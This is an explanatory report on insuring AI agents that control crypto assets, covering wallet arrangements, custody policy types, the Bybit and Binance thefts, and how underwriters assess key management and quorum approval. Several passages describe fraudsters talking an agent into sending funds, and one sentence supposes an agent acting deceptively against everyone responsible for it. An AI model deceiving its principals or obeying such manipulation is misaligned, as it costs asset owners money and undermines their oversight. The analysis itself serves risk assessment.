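# Insuring AI agents that hold assets: custody underwriting, pricing and insurance as safety regulation

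## What it means for an AI agent to hold assets, and what an insurer needs to know

Insurance for AI agents that hold assets covers the theft, loss or mistaken transfer of money the agents can move. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending payments, with little or no human approval of each step. The assets are mostly cryptocurrencies and stablecoins (tokens that their issuers try to keep equal in value to a currency such as the dollar), because a program can hold these directly, though some agents spend from an ordinary bank card.

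Insurers already cover custodians, the firms that hold cryptocurrency for other people. Lockton's *Cryptocurrency insurance*, a guide from an insurance broker based on a 2023 talk, places that cover in two older markets: the crime market, which covers theft and fraud, and the specie market, which developed around bullion, jewellery and fine art. Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer takes and on what terms, ask a custodian which people can approve a transfer, but with an AI agent there may be no such person. How much of the older practice still applies in that case depends on how keys and payments work.

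### Keys, ledgers and custodians

A blockchain is a record of who owns which tokens, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Each holding sits at an address, which has a pair of codes called a public key and a private key. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares the public key to an e-mail address, which anyone may know, and the private key to a password. Unlike a password, a private key cannot be changed or replaced, so an owner who loses it with no backup loses the assets for good. A wallet stores the keys rather than the tokens, which exist only as entries on the blockchain.

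To make a payment, the wallet software writes an instruction to move an amount from one address to another and uses the private key to compute a digital signature on it. The computers that keep the record check the signature against the public key, check that the balance is large enough, and enter the transfer. They cannot tell whether the owner, a thief or a program acting in error produced the signature. The law firm King & Spalding notes that anyone with access to the key can transfer the assets, so a broker that must show it alone controls a customer's assets can no longer promise this once somebody has copied the key.

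A bank can undo a card payment because banks and card networks keep the ledger. Cryptocurrencies have no central authority that can cancel an entry, so a victim usually gets the tokens back only if whoever now controls them signs a new transfer. There are exceptions, but an insurer cannot count on them. In 2016 most of the Ethereum network adopted a rewritten ledger after a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, and the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at a given address if they hear of a theft before the thief has swapped them for something else.

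A custodian holds its customers' private keys, checks who is asking for a transfer, and signs. It may keep keys in a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet, or in cold storage, which is offline, and most large custodians use both. Common controls on transfers include a list of approved recipients, a compulsory delay, and quorum approval, which requires a set number of separate approvers, such as two of three. Each control adds a step between the request and the signature, which has traditionally given a person the chance to notice that a request is wrong. In exchange, the customer takes on a different risk. The SEC's staff warn that if the custodian is hacked, shuts down or goes bankrupt, the customer may lose access to everything the custodian held for it.

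### Four arrangements that share one name

People say an agent "has a wallet" to describe at least four arrangements. For an insurer, the main difference between them is who, apart from the agent, can stop a payment before it becomes final.

**The agent can read the raw key.** Developers can set up an agent this way with elizaOS, an open-source agent framework. According to elizaOS's *Overview* of its plugin for the Solana blockchain, the developer pastes a private key into the agent's configuration. A one-line instruction in plain English is then enough for the agent to send tokens to any Solana address or swap a whole holding of one token for another, without anyone else's approval. The operator can intervene only by spotting trouble in time to switch off the program or empty the wallet first with a second copy of the key. It is riskier still for the agent to generate its own key in conversation.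 The developer documentation for Base, a blockchain network that grew out of the exchange Coinbase, advises against this because the key stays in the agent's conversation history, where other systems can log or leak it.

**The agent asks a wallet service to sign.** In a wallet of this type sold by Coinbase, the agent logs in with a one-time code sent by e-mail and requests a transfer without seeing the private key, which stays on Coinbase's systems. Before sending anything to the blockchain, Coinbase applies a spending cap (a limit on balance, payment size or daily outflow, enforced by software the agent cannot change) and screens the transfer against US sanctions lists. Coinbase can therefore stop a payment, and whoever sets the cap blocks any payment above it. A payment below the cap to an address that passes the screening will normally go through, even if a fraudster talked the agent into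 it. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers a variant in which each signature requires two shares of a key. Circle tells customers that they retain custody and that it cannot move funds without their authorisation. That wording may matter a good deal in deciding who bears a loss.

**The agent spends from a person's account or card.** The payments company Stripe supports this through its consumer wallet, Link. Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend* says that the agent submits a spend request with an amount and a written reason, the customer approves or declines it within 30 minutes, and Link then issues a single-use payment credential. The agent never receives the customer's real card number, and raising the amount requires a new approval. The customer can stop a payment by declining it or disconnecting the agent, Link can block it through spending limits, and the card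 issuer can refuse the charge. Refunds are also possible afterwards, which a blockchain does not offer. The weak point is that the agent writes the explanation the customer reads before approving, so an agent that has been fooled can unintentionally pass the error on. Link also leaves the customer "responsible for all purchases your agent makes", even if the agent buys a different product from the one first shown.

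**The agent controls a smart contract**, a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and releases them according to its code. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a version with two keys. The owner creates the contract from an ordinary wallet and deposits money, and the agent holds an operator key that can spend only that money. The owner can withdraw the money, replace the operator key or set it to zero at any time. This stops the agent, but the owner cannot veto a particular payment, and TON warns that an agent may spend the entire balance before the owner reacts. It advises depositing only what one can afford to lose. The contracts are a developer preview that nobody has formally audited. TON's agent holds its operator key directly, so it can spend the wallet's balance as freely as any agent with a raw key. Other contracts can include a spending cap or require quorum approval,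 in which case the code blocks any payment that exceeds the cap or lacks approval.

### Who the policyholder can be

The agent legally owns nothing in any of these arrangements. Li, an actuary, reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. Li relies on an essay by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who place responsibility on the people or companies behind the agent as its principals. An agent therefore cannot be a party to an insurance contract. It also lacks an insurable interest, which the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines as a relationship to the insured thing such that its loss would cost the policyholder money.

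Four parties can have such an interest: the developer who built the agent, the operator who runs it, the wallet provider who holds keys or signs, and the owner of the assets. One firm may fill several of these roles. Each may want first-party cover, which pays for its own losses, or liability cover, which pays what it owes to others. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that developers, operators and the companies that supply the underlying AI models all need both. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is in the business of insuring AI, so the case for more insurance comes from an interested party, though academics and staff of AI laboratories also contributed.)

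Suppose a fraudster persuades a trading agent to send $200,000 of a customer's stablecoins through a wallet service. The customer has a first-party loss and may sue the operator. The operator may blame the developer for weak defences, and the wallet service will say that it signed a request from an authorised account, within the agreed cap. If the thief had instead broken into the wallet service's servers and taken the keys, the claim would probably begin with the wallet service. The customer loses the same amount in both cases, but a different policy covers the loss, or none does. Courts may also hold more than one party liable. Li cites a 2024 ruling in which a California district court let a discrimination case proceed on the basis that both an employer and Workday, which supplied its hiring software, could be directly liable.

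### The terms of a policy

The premium is the price of cover. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, either for one claim or for all claims in the policy period, and the deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. For example, a policy might have a limit of $500,000 and a deductible of $50,000, which is subtracted from the loss before the limit is applied. If an agent loses $300,000, the insurer pays $250,000. If it loses $2 million, the insurer pays $500,000 and the policyholder bears the other $1.5 million.

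Insurers can buy insurance too, which is called reinsurance. It passes part of their risk to another insurer, so they can write larger policies and survive a year of heavy losses. One reinsurer may therefore cover dozens of insurers that, without knowing it, all insure users of the same wallet software.

Every line of insurance faces adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers tend to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from the safest. If an operator who keeps a raw key in a configuration file pays the same premium as one who approves each purchase by fingerprint, the careful operator is overcharged and may leave, and the insurer must then raise the price for those who stay. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, found more interest in cover among firms that use generative AI extensively or have already had a serious incident. This is only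 an early hint of adverse selection in AI, since heavy users have more to insure whether or not they are careless.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once a loss is insured. Approval steps slow an agent down, and its operator has less reason to keep them when an insurer covers the losses. Deductibles exist partly to counter this by making the policyholder pay part of every loss.

### When a risk is insurable

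*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes eight criteria for insurability associated with a 1982 work by Berliner and reduces them to six. Trout and colleagues use a similar list of five. The common core is that an insurer wants many comparable exposures, accidental and measurable losses, limited correlation between those losses, and a premium that customers will pay.

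Comparable exposures matter because an insurer can predict the average loss across a large group far better than the loss of any one member. There are many agents, but two of them may have little in common, as the four arrangements above show. Trout and colleagues point out that even agents that do the same job differ widely in their safeguards. An operator can also change those safeguards during a policy.

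A loss is accidental if the policyholder did not intend it, so theft by an outsider qualifies. But it can be hard to prove that a loss was accidental, because a blockchain address need not carry its owner's name. A dishonest owner could have an agent send money to an address the owner secretly controls, then report it as lost. An agent might also act deceptively against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. Trout and colleagues think traditional policies do not adequately address whether exclusions for deliberate acts would then apply.

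Losses of crypto assets are easier to measure than losses of most other property, because the ledger shows what left, when, and to which address. The cause of a loss is harder to establish. Li describes the audit trail that agents leave as thin and their behaviour as nondeterministic, meaning that the same instruction can produce different actions on different days. An insurer also has to estimate the frequency and severity of losses, and past claims are a poor guide when the technology changes within months.

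Correlation worries insurers because it can make the worst years far more expensive without changing the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 agent wallets hold $100,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of losing everything in a year. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $1 million, which comes to $1,000 a wallet. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $100,000 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), about $315,000. If instead a single flaw has a 1% chance of emptying all the wallets at once, the expected loss is still $1 million, but the standard deviation is nearly $10 million. Solvency rules typically require an insurer to withstand the worst year in 200, as Trout and colleagues note. Claims in that year would be about $1.9 million if the losses are independent and $100 million if they all come from the shared flaw. Three suppliers of AI models account for over 80% of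 deployments by the figures Trout and colleagues use, so real agents lie somewhere between the two cases, but nobody yet knows how close they are to either.

The premium has to cover the expected loss plus a loading, which is the amount added for uncertainty, capital and costs. In the second case, the loading could price most customers out. Businesses do seem to want cover. Trout and colleagues cite a Geneva Association survey in which over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. But the respondents didn't have to commit to a purchase, and an extra 10% on an existing premium may not buy much cover.

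The Geneva Association judges that generative AI strains the old criteria for insurability most on the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the insurer's lack of information. An agent's wallet is easier to insure than most uses of AI on the first of these, because the owner's direct loss cannot exceed the balance, which the owner chooses. An operator or developer who faces lawsuits has no such limit, and a single incident could cost a wallet provider the balances of all its customers.

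## What custody policies cover: stolen keys, lost keys and deceived signers

A custodian can lose its customers' assets to a burglar, a fire, a hacker, a dishonest employee or a fault in its own software. No standard policy covers all of these, so custodians buy several, each covering only certain causes of loss. After a theft, the custodian and its insurers may therefore argue more about how the assets were taken than about the amount.

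### Four kinds of policy and what triggers them

The table combines definitions from the specialist crypto insurer Evertas, the custodian Komainu's client guide *Understanding Insurance in Digital Asset Custody* (updated April 2026), and Reuters' explainer on crypto insurance, *Binance's $6.3 bil. hack* (2026).

| Policy | Event that triggers payment | Storage it suits | What it usually leaves out |
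|---|---|---|---|
| Specie | Loss, theft or destruction of a physical object that holds a key, such as a signing device in a vault | Cold | Remote thefts |
| Crime | Theft or fraud by outsiders or staff, including computer fraud | Mainly hot | Accidents, and fraud by the policyholder itself |
| Cyber | A breach of the policyholder's computer systems | Mainly hot | The value of stolen tokens |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | A failure of software or equipment that destroys assets or cuts off access to them | Either | Theft, unless a customer can blame it on faulty service |

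Komainu finds that specie cover is cheaper than crime cover and available with higher limits. That makes sense, since a thief usually has to enter a guarded building to take an offline key, while anyone with an internet connection can attack a hot wallet.

Policy labels do not have uniform meanings. Evertas defines "fidelity and crime" cover as protection against fraud by employees and does not mention outsiders. Reuters puts theft, scams and social engineering (tricking staff into helping a thief) under the same heading. A custodian with "crime cover" can only tell from the clauses whether the policy covers theft by outsiders.

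Cyber cover has the most misleading name of the four because, according to Reuters, it generally excludes the loss or transfer of funds. It pays for investigators, lawyers and letters to customers after a breach, and for some claims by third parties. A custodian that loses $50 million of tokens to a hacker may recover the cost of the investigation but nothing for the tokens, unless it has added specific cover for digital assets. Standard crime policies have a similar gap because insurers wrote them for cash, securities and precious metals. The law firm Haynes Boone therefore advises buyers, in its *2026 New York Insurance Academy Key Takeaways* (2026), to check that a policy includes their digital assets and values them correctly.

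Of the four types of cover, only technology E&O centres on losses that don't involve theft. Evertas gives the examples of a flawed smart contract that loses assets and corrupted storage that makes a private key unreadable. Technology E&O developed from ordinary E&O cover, which is liability insurance for bad professional work.

Reuters lists three common exclusions in digital asset policies: changes in the assets' value, fraud by the policyholder, and "unsecured or negligent key management". The last could remove much of the cover, because most successful thefts exploit some lapse, and after a claim the insurer examines whether the firm followed the security procedures that the policy required. A custodian therefore needs to know before it buys a policy which lapses would let the insurer refuse to pay.

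### BitGo and the meaning of "insured"

In February 2019 the custodian BitGo announced $100 million of cover from ten underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers, called syndicates, share large or unusual risks. Its press release named "third-party hacks" among the risks covered. One of the ten underwriters objected in an e-mail to brokers, which the news site CoinDesk obtained and reported in *Underwriter Claims Crypto Custodian BitGo Exaggerated Insurance Coverage* (2019).

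The underwriter wrote that BitGo's specie policy did not cover remote hacks. It covered only "storage media" in secure storage, not keys that leaked while BitGo was generating them, transporting them or using them to make a transaction. The policy would pay for a hack only if the hacker had physical access to the offline key.

BitGo answered that its press release had limited the cover to assets whose offline keys it held entirely itself, and that Lloyd's had approved the wording. It also defined "hack" more broadly, arguing that in cold storage the term includes unauthorised access to the key's characters as well as theft of the hardware. It said an attacker might get those characters with a USB device or a frequency reader. Neither side claimed that the policy covered hot wallets, but they disagreed about theft of the key without the device.

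The objection came from one anonymous member of the panel, and Lloyd's and the lead underwriter, AmTrust, declined to comment. A court might have accepted either reading. But a customer who saw only the press release could not have known that one of the insurers disagreed with BitGo about what the policy covered.

The way insurers share such policies makes this kind of disagreement more likely. They form a "tower", in which the lead underwriter covers, say, the first $10 million of losses and others cover the layers above it. The upper layers earn a smaller premium because fewer losses reach them. On a $25 million loss, the lead would pay $10 million and the insurers above it $15 million. The underwriter that objected had a smaller share higher up the tower, and complained that it had no say over the press release because it did not lead the policy.

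A large limit can overstate a customer's protection even when everyone agrees that the policy covers the loss. Komainu warns its clients that the advertised limit may apply only to cold storage, and that other clients may have lost assets in the same event. If a custodian holds $2 billion for customers who share a $100 million limit, a total loss leaves each of them with five cents of insurance money per dollar. A customer can avoid sharing by buying a separate, "ring-fenced" policy that only it can claim on.

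### A limit that follows the price

Cover for hot wallets was scarce when BitGo made its announcement, and some large exchanges kept reserves of bitcoin instead. A year later Atrium, a Lloyd's syndicate, and Coincover, a firm that protects crypto wallets against theft and loss, launched a policy for hot wallets with limits starting at £1,000. Lloyd's (2020) described it as the first of its kind because the limit rises and falls with the price of the assets.

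Suppose a wallet holds 10 bitcoin at $10,000 each, and a conventional policy has a limit of $100,000. If the price doubles before a theft, the owner loses $200,000 and the insurer pays at most $100,000. Under the Atrium policy, the limit would have risen to $200,000. If the price had halved instead, the Atrium limit would have fallen to $50,000, the new cost of replacing the coins. The policy does not cover a drop in the price of coins that are still safely in the wallet.

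The insurer takes over a risk that the policyholder would otherwise bear. Its exposure grows when prices rise, and because cryptocurrency prices tend to move together, it grows on many policies at once. The insurer's capital is in pounds or dollars, so it does not grow to match. This was manageable at Coincover's scale. Lloyd's reported that the firm protected more than $300 million of crypto in over 15,000 wallets, or about $20,000 a wallet. If the coins in one such wallet double in price, a theft could cost the insurers up to another $20,000. For an exchange's hot wallet, the same price rise could add hundreds of millions.

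Lloyd's also calls it a liability policy. That suggests the policyholder is the firm that manages the wallet, so a robbed customer's protection would depend on what that firm owes the customer.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a fire in a vault destroys the only device holding the key to $30 million of bitcoin. This is the clearest case for specie cover, as long as the policy insures the device for the value of the bitcoin it controls rather than the price of the hardware. If the custodian has a backup of the key elsewhere, it has lost only the hardware. If the key was instead on a hot-wallet server and the fire was in a data centre, a crime insurer can object that nobody stole anything, and a property insurer would pay only for the server. That leaves technology E&O cover, but the insurer might argue that the fire was an accident to a building rather than a failure of technology.

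The loss is also hard to prove. Coins whose key has burned look the same on the blockchain as coins whose owner still has the key, so an insurer that pays the $30 million has to trust that nobody kept another copy of the key.

Custody policies may not cover an insider who copies a key. Say an employee photographs a key while the custodian is generating it, then empties the address from home a year later, though the device never left the vault. The BitGo underwriter would have refused the claim because the key leaked during generation, but on BitGo's reading the employee stole the key and the policy should pay. Crime cover for dishonest staff fits better, but the custodian may have to show that an employee did it, which it can't do from the ledger. Reuters notes that the difference between a hacker with stolen credentials and an employee who deliberately moves the assets can determine which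 policy pays. If the thief is a founder who controls the company, the insurer may invoke the exclusion for the policyholder's own fraud, and customers could be left with only a claim against a firm that has no assets.

For an ordinary hot-wallet hack, the custodian needs a crime policy that names digital assets. If thieves took $40 million in tokens and the custodian spent another $3 million on investigators and lawyers, a $10 million crime limit and adequate cyber cover would let it recover $10 million for the tokens and up to $3 million for the costs. It would still have to find $30 million for its customers. The policy definitions work well enough here, but the crime limit is too low.

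Custody controls work worst when authorised people approve the theft. On 21 February 2025 attackers took about $1.5 billion of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from a cold wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. The wallet was a smart contract that required approval from a quorum of signers, who kept their keys on hardware devices. The attackers had compromised a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff viewed their transactions. The page showed a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but the signers were approving an instruction that replaced the cold wallet's code with code the attackers controlled. The attackers stole no keys or devices, and the quorum rule worked as designed.

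A specie insurer would see no physical loss here, although most people would say the assets were in cold storage. The BitGo underwriter had also expressly ruled out losses from the transaction phase. Under a crime policy, Bybit could have argued that this was computer fraud because the attackers tampered with software to cause a transfer. An insurer could reply that Bybit's own staff had authorised the transfer with genuine keys. Many crime policies exclude property that the policyholder hands over voluntarily, even to a fraudster, and cover losses from deceived staff only under a social engineering clause with a sublimit (a lower limit for one type of loss). Classifying the loss as social engineering rather than computer fraud could therefore cut the payment from the full limit to a small part of it.

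A claim against Safe might also have reached Safe's own liability insurer, but a software supplier is unlikely to carry anything near $1.5 billion of cover. Bybit replaced the stolen ether through loans, large deposits and market purchases. Haynes Boone reports that most crypto hacks rely on social engineering and phishing, so a policy with a low sublimit for deceived staff gives little cover against the most common kind of attack.

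### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters report on the exchange's own investigation, the attackers first moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five hot wallets in four minutes. They then took bitcoin and other currencies, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

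In its *Security Incident Update* the day after the theft, Binance said that the attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit withdrawals through an internal service, and that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key. Its fuller report of 3 November, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), described a five-month campaign against several employees. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he did and whom he worked with. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews with a fake company and downloaded a coding test containing malware.

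On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, working from one developer's computer with the other's stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers for Binance's wallets. Like an agent that asks a wallet service to sign, they could spend the money without ever seeing a key. The Straits Times reports 50 signing transactions. Binance suspended customer withdrawals, but this did not stop all the transfers, and during the theft it had to devise new procedures to revoke the permissions.

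This looks more like computer fraud than the Bybit theft does. The attackers tricked engineers into installing software, but according to Binance, they did not trick any signer into approving a transfer. A claim would fit most naturally under a crime policy that covered hot wallets and theft by outsiders.

An insurer might still refuse to pay because of who the thieves were. The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance theft, and North Korea has denied it. Marcos Alvarez of the rating agency Morningstar DBRS told Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Binance $6.3 Billion Heist Prompting Closer Scrutiny By Insurers* (2026), that cyber policies placed at Lloyd's have generally had to exclude state-backed attacks since 2023. No major loss has yet tested how well these exclusions hold up. The FBI also attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea, so a policy with a broad exclusion of this kind may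 not pay for the two largest crypto thefts on record.

The public evidence suggests that insurance paid little or none of Binance's loss. Sellers (2026), in *Binance’s US$6.3bn hack began with a fake job offer*, reported that the exchange had no cyber cover and absorbed the loss from its own reserves. It may still have had a crime policy, which would have mattered more because cyber policies seldom pay for stolen tokens. Binance did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about its insurance.

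In a statement of 31 October, Binance (2026) said that it had set aside more than $6.34 billion of company funds, and it named three sources of money. None was an outside insurer:

- The Secure Asset Fund for Users (SAFU) is an emergency reserve that Binance set up in 2018 and built from a share of its trading fees.
- The Futures Insurance Fund is, despite its name, another of Binance's own reserves. It normally absorbs losses left by traders whose positions have gone bankrupt, and Binance used the part above the level it is required to keep.
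- The corporate treasury is the company's own money.

SAFU can have paid only a small part of the reimbursement. *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack* (Stone, 2026) reports that 7,499 bitcoin left the fund on 31 October and that slightly more remained, worth about $580 million at 3 November prices. The fund therefore spent less than a tenth of the stolen $6.3 billion, and the treasury and the futures fund must have supplied most of the rest. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Binance had reimbursed its users by 3 December, when SAFU stood at about $500 million. Binance has promised to restore the fund to about $1 billion. Some of the stolen assets may also be recovered, since Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of them by early November.

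With a reserve, unlike a policy, no insurer can dispute the trigger or point to an exclusion. But the firm still bears the whole loss, so its customers depend on its solvency. SAFU is also held in bitcoin, so it shrinks when the price of bitcoin falls, and a large theft can cause such a fall. Binance could find more than $6 billion within days, but a smaller exchange that lost a similar share of its assets might have had to choose between an insurance claim and bankruptcy.

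### How much cover a custodian can buy

Capacity is the most that all willing insurers together will cover for one risk, such as a single custodian's cold storage. An executive at the broker Aon told S&P Global that capacity was about $900 million per risk for specie cover of cold wallets and $75 million for crime cover of hot wallets and "warm" ones, which combine online and offline storage (Dyson, Dumaual and Jacobs 2022). Some new entrants to the hot-wallet market offered $5 million or less each, so reaching $75 million would have taken at least fifteen of them. A custodian could get more cover through a captive, an insurance company that it owns, but it would still bear much of the risk itself.

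Figures for 2026 are less complete. The closest for cold storage is Komainu's arrangement for up to $820 million of additional specie cover, which its customers can use to buy their own ring-fenced policies. This is one custodian's facility, not a measure of the whole market, but it suggests that capacity for a well-regarded custodian is still around the level Aon described. Capacity may even be higher, because the $820 million is in addition to Komainu's existing policies.

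There is no comparable figure for hot wallets, only signs that capacity is growing. Komainu reports more competition among crime insurers than among those able to lead a specie policy, and describes a "soft" market, in which insurers compete on price and terms. Some crime policies now expressly cover the manipulation of a smart contract. Even so, experts told Reuters that neither a single available policy nor several together could cover a loss of Binance's size. Hot-wallet capacity would have had to grow 84-fold in four years, from $75 million in 2022, to cover the whole loss.

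A custodian cannot tell from estimates of the total market how much cover one exchange can buy for one set of hot wallets. Claims Journal cites a Grand View Research projection that values global crypto insurance at $13.8 billion in 2026.

The Binance theft may change the wording of policies more than their size. Jacqueline Quintal of the broker Marsh told Reuters that she did not expect material changes in capacity, pricing or coverage, but that insurers would probably ask whether clients were open to a similar attack. David Rogers of Gallagher, another broker, thought the first question would be how much money a client kept at Binance. Brokers have some interest in a calm market because they earn their living by placing cover, but the other industry insiders Reuters interviewed did not predict a broad retreat either. Most policies run for a year, so the effects will appear gradually as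 custodians renew. Alan Lyons, an insurance lawyer at the firm Herrick, expects tighter wordings and clearer exclusions. A custodian could then renew with the same limit but be covered for fewer kinds of theft.

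## How underwriters judge key management, hot-wallet exposure and staff controls

Underwriters have few past claims to help them decide which custodians to cover, so they study how a custodian makes, stores and uses its keys, and try to work out how someone would rob it.

### From questionnaire to policy

A custodian usually applies through a broker, who puts together a file for several insurers. *Digital Asset Insurance Landscape Presentation* (Knox, 2020), a talk to a committee of the US derivatives regulator, lists 21 items that insurers request. These include the managers' backgrounds, any lawsuits, how often the company moves assets between hot and cold storage, and whether it has tested its backup systems by switching over to them. Applicants for hot-wallet cover also had to give insurers a detailed presentation.

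The applicant then completes an application form. Inigo's *Digital Asset Crime* (2026), which one Lloyd's insurer uses for crime cover, has 74 questions. The applicant must list its losses from the past five years, insured or not, and disclose anything it knows, or ought to know, that would influence a prudent insurer. A director or officer signs the form no more than 30 days before the policy starts.

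The wording follows the UK's Insurance Act 2015, under which the penalty for a wrong answer depends on why the custodian gave it. If the custodian lied or was reckless, the insurer can refuse every claim and keep the premium. Suppose instead that the custodian carelessly understated its hot-wallet balance, and the insurer charged $1 million but would have charged $2 million had it known the true figure. The insurer can then pay only half of the claim.

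Insurers vary in how closely they check the answers. Evertas (2023) examines a custodian's code and governance as well as its physical, personnel and network security, and argues that nobody could assess the code without understanding programming and security. Evertas sells that expertise, but its point is hard to dispute. Lockton advertises a facility that gives its clients access to more than $850 million of London custody cover without a survey by an outside firm. Skipping the survey saves time and money, but leaves the insurer more dependent on what the custodian says about itself.

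### What Lloyd's told its underwriters to evaluate

In 2018 Lloyd's issued Market Bulletin Y5196, which told the firms that manage its syndicates to be cautious with crypto assets. Lloyd's later moved the guidance into a general handbook, *Performance Management*, and the crypto section still appears in a marked-up copy of the 2024 edition. Underwriters had to evaluate the security and confidentiality of private keys, and whether the policy covered hot storage, cold storage or both. They also had to consider hacking, failures of the blockchain itself, price swings, and the identity of the policyholder where some parties to a transaction were anonymous.

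Lloyd's also told them to evaluate the integrity of the code behind the insured risk, and how later updates would change that risk. This is difficult because a custodian may change its software every week, so by the third month of a policy the insurer may be covering code that none of its staff has seen. The underwriter therefore has to judge the custodian's procedure for changing code as well as the code itself. Inigo asks whether someone independent approves every software change before it takes effect. Such approval makes it less likely that a programmer's mistake or deliberate back door will reach the system that signs transfers.

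The handbook also required a limit fixed in ordinary currency, so that crypto prices could not change it during the policy. This rule is hard to reconcile with the policy limit that Atrium, itself a Lloyd's syndicate, launched in 2020, which moves with crypto prices.

The guidance has probably lapsed. Sections that Lloyd's kept have both old and new page numbers in the contents list of the marked-up 2024 edition. The crypto section has only its old number, which suggests that Lloyd's deleted it, though it gave no reason. From the 2027 underwriting year, Lloyd's syndicates must record crypto custody under its own specie code, GY, according to Turk (2026), in *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes*. The code should help Lloyd's see how much custody risk its syndicates have taken on, but it does not specify what underwriters should inspect.

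### Making, copying and storing keys

Most wallets derive their private keys from a seed, a long random number that software can also display as a list of words, often 24. Anyone with the words can rebuild every key. James Croome, an underwriter at the insurer Arch, told Insurance Journal (2019) that he needed to understand the entire life of a key, because a breach at any stage could cause a loss. In Norton Rose Fulbright's *Protecting digital assets risks*, Croome explains that the insurer of a key protects knowledge of a number rather than possession of an object such as a painting.

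Underwriters look closely at the key ceremony, the supervised procedure in which a custodian creates a seed. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Digital Asset Business Custody Code of Practice* (2022) sets strict rules for the custodians the Authority regulates. At least three people must create the seed together, and none of them may ever possess all of it. They may not later sign transfers or use the systems that send them. After the seed is created, the custodian must destroy any traces of it left on the equipment. These rules make it less likely that an insider will keep a copy of the seed and use it years later.

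The authority also requires at least 256 bits of randomness, which allows about 10^77 possible seeds, too many for any thief to search. A faulty generator that produced only 32 bits would allow about 4.3 billion, and a thief could try them all on an ordinary computer.

Backups protect a custodian from permanent loss in a fire or an equipment failure, but each backup is another copy to steal. Bermuda requires custodians to split the word list into at least two parts and never keep enough parts in one building to make a transfer. If recovery takes both halves of a list, a burglar at one site gets nothing usable. A fire at that site would destroy the backup, but the custodian could make a new one from the original key. Inigo asks applicants whether they check that their backups work.

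The authority recommends keeping important keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs internally and is built not to release the key. This makes it harder for a hacker who breaks into a server to copy the key for use elsewhere. It does not stop a hacker who can send the device a valid-looking request, which is roughly how the Binance attackers spent money without finding a key. An alternative is multi-party computation (MPC), in which several computers each hold a share of the key and sign together without ever assembling it. Another company may hold some of the shares. In *Digital Asset Insurance*, a broker's presentation on crime and specie cover, Hanson (2020) noted that an applicant must demonstrate "care, custody and control" of the assets.

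If another company stores the keys, Inigo asks how much liability that company accepts. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the custodian's right to sue whoever caused the loss. That right is worth little if the storage company's contract limits its liability to a year's fees.

### Approving a transfer

Quorum approval makes theft rarer because a thief has to compromise several people or devices instead of one. How much rarer depends on what the signers have in common.

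Suppose a wallet has three signers, any two of whom can approve a transfer, and each independently has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least two are compromised is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, compared with a 2% chance of theft with a single signer. Now suppose all three view transfers through the same interface, which has a 0.5% chance of being compromised. Either failure allows a theft, so the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.0012) × (1 − 0.005), or about 0.62%. On a wallet holding $100 million, the shared interface raises the expected annual loss from about $120,000 to about $620,000 and accounts for roughly four-fifths of the new total.

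Adding signers does little to reduce the total risk because they all use the same interface. With a three-of-five quorum, the chance that enough individual signers are compromised falls to less than 0.01%, but the total risk is still about 0.51%. Keeping the original three signers and halving the risk from the interface lowers the total to about 0.37%. An underwriter who only counts signatures would reward adding signers, even though it reduces the risk less.

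The 2% and 0.5% are illustrative, and nobody has enough data to estimate either precisely. But the ranking holds over a wide range of values, because defeating a quorum through independent failures takes several unlikely events, whose probabilities multiply, while a shared cause takes only one. The Bybit theft had a shared cause, since every signer relied on the same altered web page.

Quick detection reduces the risk from individual signers as well. The calculation above assumes that a key compromised in January is still useful to a thief in December. If the custodian notices and replaces each compromised key within a month, the thief must obtain a second key in that time. Two random dates in a year fall within a month of each other about 16% of the time, so the chance of failure from separate compromises drops from 0.12% to about 0.02%. The risk from the interface doesn't change, because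 the thief needs to break in only once.

Bermuda's rules address several shared causes. Custodians must not store enough keys for a quorum in any one place, so that one burglary cannot yield enough of them. They must also have a way to prevent signers from colluding. They can draw signers from organisations with different incentives, such as the client, the custodian and a third party, hide signers' identities from one another, or rotate signers, signing times or locations. The rule most relevant to a false display is that whoever approves a transfer must have access to the evidence for it and the expertise to evaluate that evidence. A signer who checks the recipient on a separate system may notice that the main one is wrong.

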